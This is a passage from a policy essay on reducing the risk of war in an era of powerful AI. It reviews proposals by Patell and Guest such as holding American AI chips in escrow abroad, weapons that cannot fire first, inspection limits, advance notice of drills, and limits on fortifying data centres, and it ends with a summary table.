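One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and the owner loses it if they break a promise. If the United States got its assets back after five years, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

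The stake would have to be very large, for the same reason that ordinary signals fail. Powerful AI might also make the United States so rich that losing chips that are very valuable today would no longer matter. Patell and Guest suggest raising the stake over time, or even using prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more plentiful. An American government strong enough to dominate its rivals might take the assets back by force, although it would have to reach them before the host destroyed them.

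The United States, the host and the rival would all have to agree, and the rival would have to believe that the host was independent. A large attack would be hard to hide, but the parties could still dispute whether it broke the promise. The United States justified its 2025 strikes on Iran partly as helping to defend another country, and it could describe an attack on a rival the same way. Models that run on chips abroad may also be easier for the host or a terrorist group to steal, which would weaken some safeguards.

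#### Weapons that cannot attack first

An active shield is a weapon with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use for attack. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in 1987. In the strongest version, the weapon could fire only after its sensors confirmed an enemy attack. If this constraint worked, the owner could not use the weapon for a first strike, even if a new government wanted to.

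Patell and Guest set conditions that are hard to meet:

- Rivals must be able to confirm that the constraint exists and that nobody can remove it.
- The constrained weapons must make up a large part of the arsenal, and the owner must not be secretly building unconstrained replacements.
- Neither side must be able to fool the sensors. The owner might fake an enemy attack to unlock the weapon, and the enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked.

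The last condition would also complicate the negotiations, since each side would prefer rules that it secretly knew how to evade. A simpler constraint would stop a weapon from working outside a given area. The weapon would only have to determine its location, which is much easier than determining who started a war. Permissive action links show that governments can put locks on weapons, but those locks restrain individual officers, not the armed forces as a whole.

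A response team could use software that can shut down an AI system only on computers inside its own country, and let foreign specialists inspect the code. This would make the team's tools look less like weapons, but they would be useless against copies of the system that had spread abroad. Internet traffic can also disguise a computer's location, so the software would need a more reliable way to check it.

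Like missile interceptors, active shields couldn't destroy cities, but a country could still attack with other weapons and use the shields against the weakened reply. This is the main complaint about missile defence, and active shields would answer it only if the country had also constrained most of its offensive weapons. The United States and its rivals would have to agree on what counted as aggression, and cheating might be discovered only when a supposedly constrained weapon fired first. Patell and Guest describe this as speculative and far outside what national security officials would consider today.

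### Limits on what a state may build

The ABM Treaty limited missile defence to a fixed number of interceptors at known sites, which each side could count by satellite. Outsiders could check the physical parts of some AI safeguards in a similar way. Inspectors could measure the capacity of vaccine factories and the size of medical stockpiles, and satellite images could show whether a country was burying its data centres. But inspectors could not count network repairs or copies of a detection program, or easily judge how well a secret filter works.

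The owner of a model that passed inspection could remove its safeguards the next day. Patell and Guest stress that a rival would also need to know that no other powerful models existed. Checking this might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country, which few governments would welcome.

Suppose a country declares 200 laboratories and breaks the rules at ten of them. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have about a 66 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten. They still have to recognise the violation, which is difficult when weapons work and vaccine research use the same equipment. Random visits to declared laboratories will also not find work in a laboratory that the country never declared.

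Limits on medical protection, such as a limit on vaccine factories, would also cause extra deaths in every serious epidemic, whereas a limit on interceptors makes a difference only if somebody fires missiles. Terrorists would not be bound by the medical limits, so governments would have good reason to refuse such limits.

Governments could limit how suddenly they introduce protections that favour whoever starts a war. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, European states, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada gave at least 42 days' notice of large military exercises. A similar rule could require notice of mass vaccinations and large emergency drills, with an exception for real outbreaks. Vaccinating hundreds of thousands of soldiers in secret would be difficult, so other states would often detect cheating. But the exception would be easy to abuse, because a government planning an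 attack could invent an outbreak or exaggerate a small one.

MAIM's supporters want an understanding that states will not fortify the data centres used for AI projects. Compliance would be partly checkable, because satellites could detect large excavations. The United States, China and their main AI companies would all have to accept the rule. The main objection is that it would leave the projects open to sabotage. Stronger cybersecurity against theft would not be visible to satellites, so a limit on construction could still allow it, but it would make projects harder for rivals to watch.

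There is little political support for formal limits. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But such judgements can quickly become outdated. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI research centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Four months later the two countries' presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue. Giving notice of drills and emergency measures would be a natural next step, because governments often publish that information anyway.

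| Proposal | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| Incident channel and shared definitions | A government mistakes an accident, or the response to it, for an attack |
| Shared test methods, outbreak data and software repairs | A third party starts a war, or one side takes more risks because only it is protected |
| Assets held by a third party | A rival attacks early because it fears future domination |
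| Active shields | A protected state becomes readier to strike first |
| Notice of drills and emergency measures | A rival mistakes protection for preparation, or a state hides preparations for a surprise attack |
| Limits on fortifying data centres | A rival attacks before the protection is complete |
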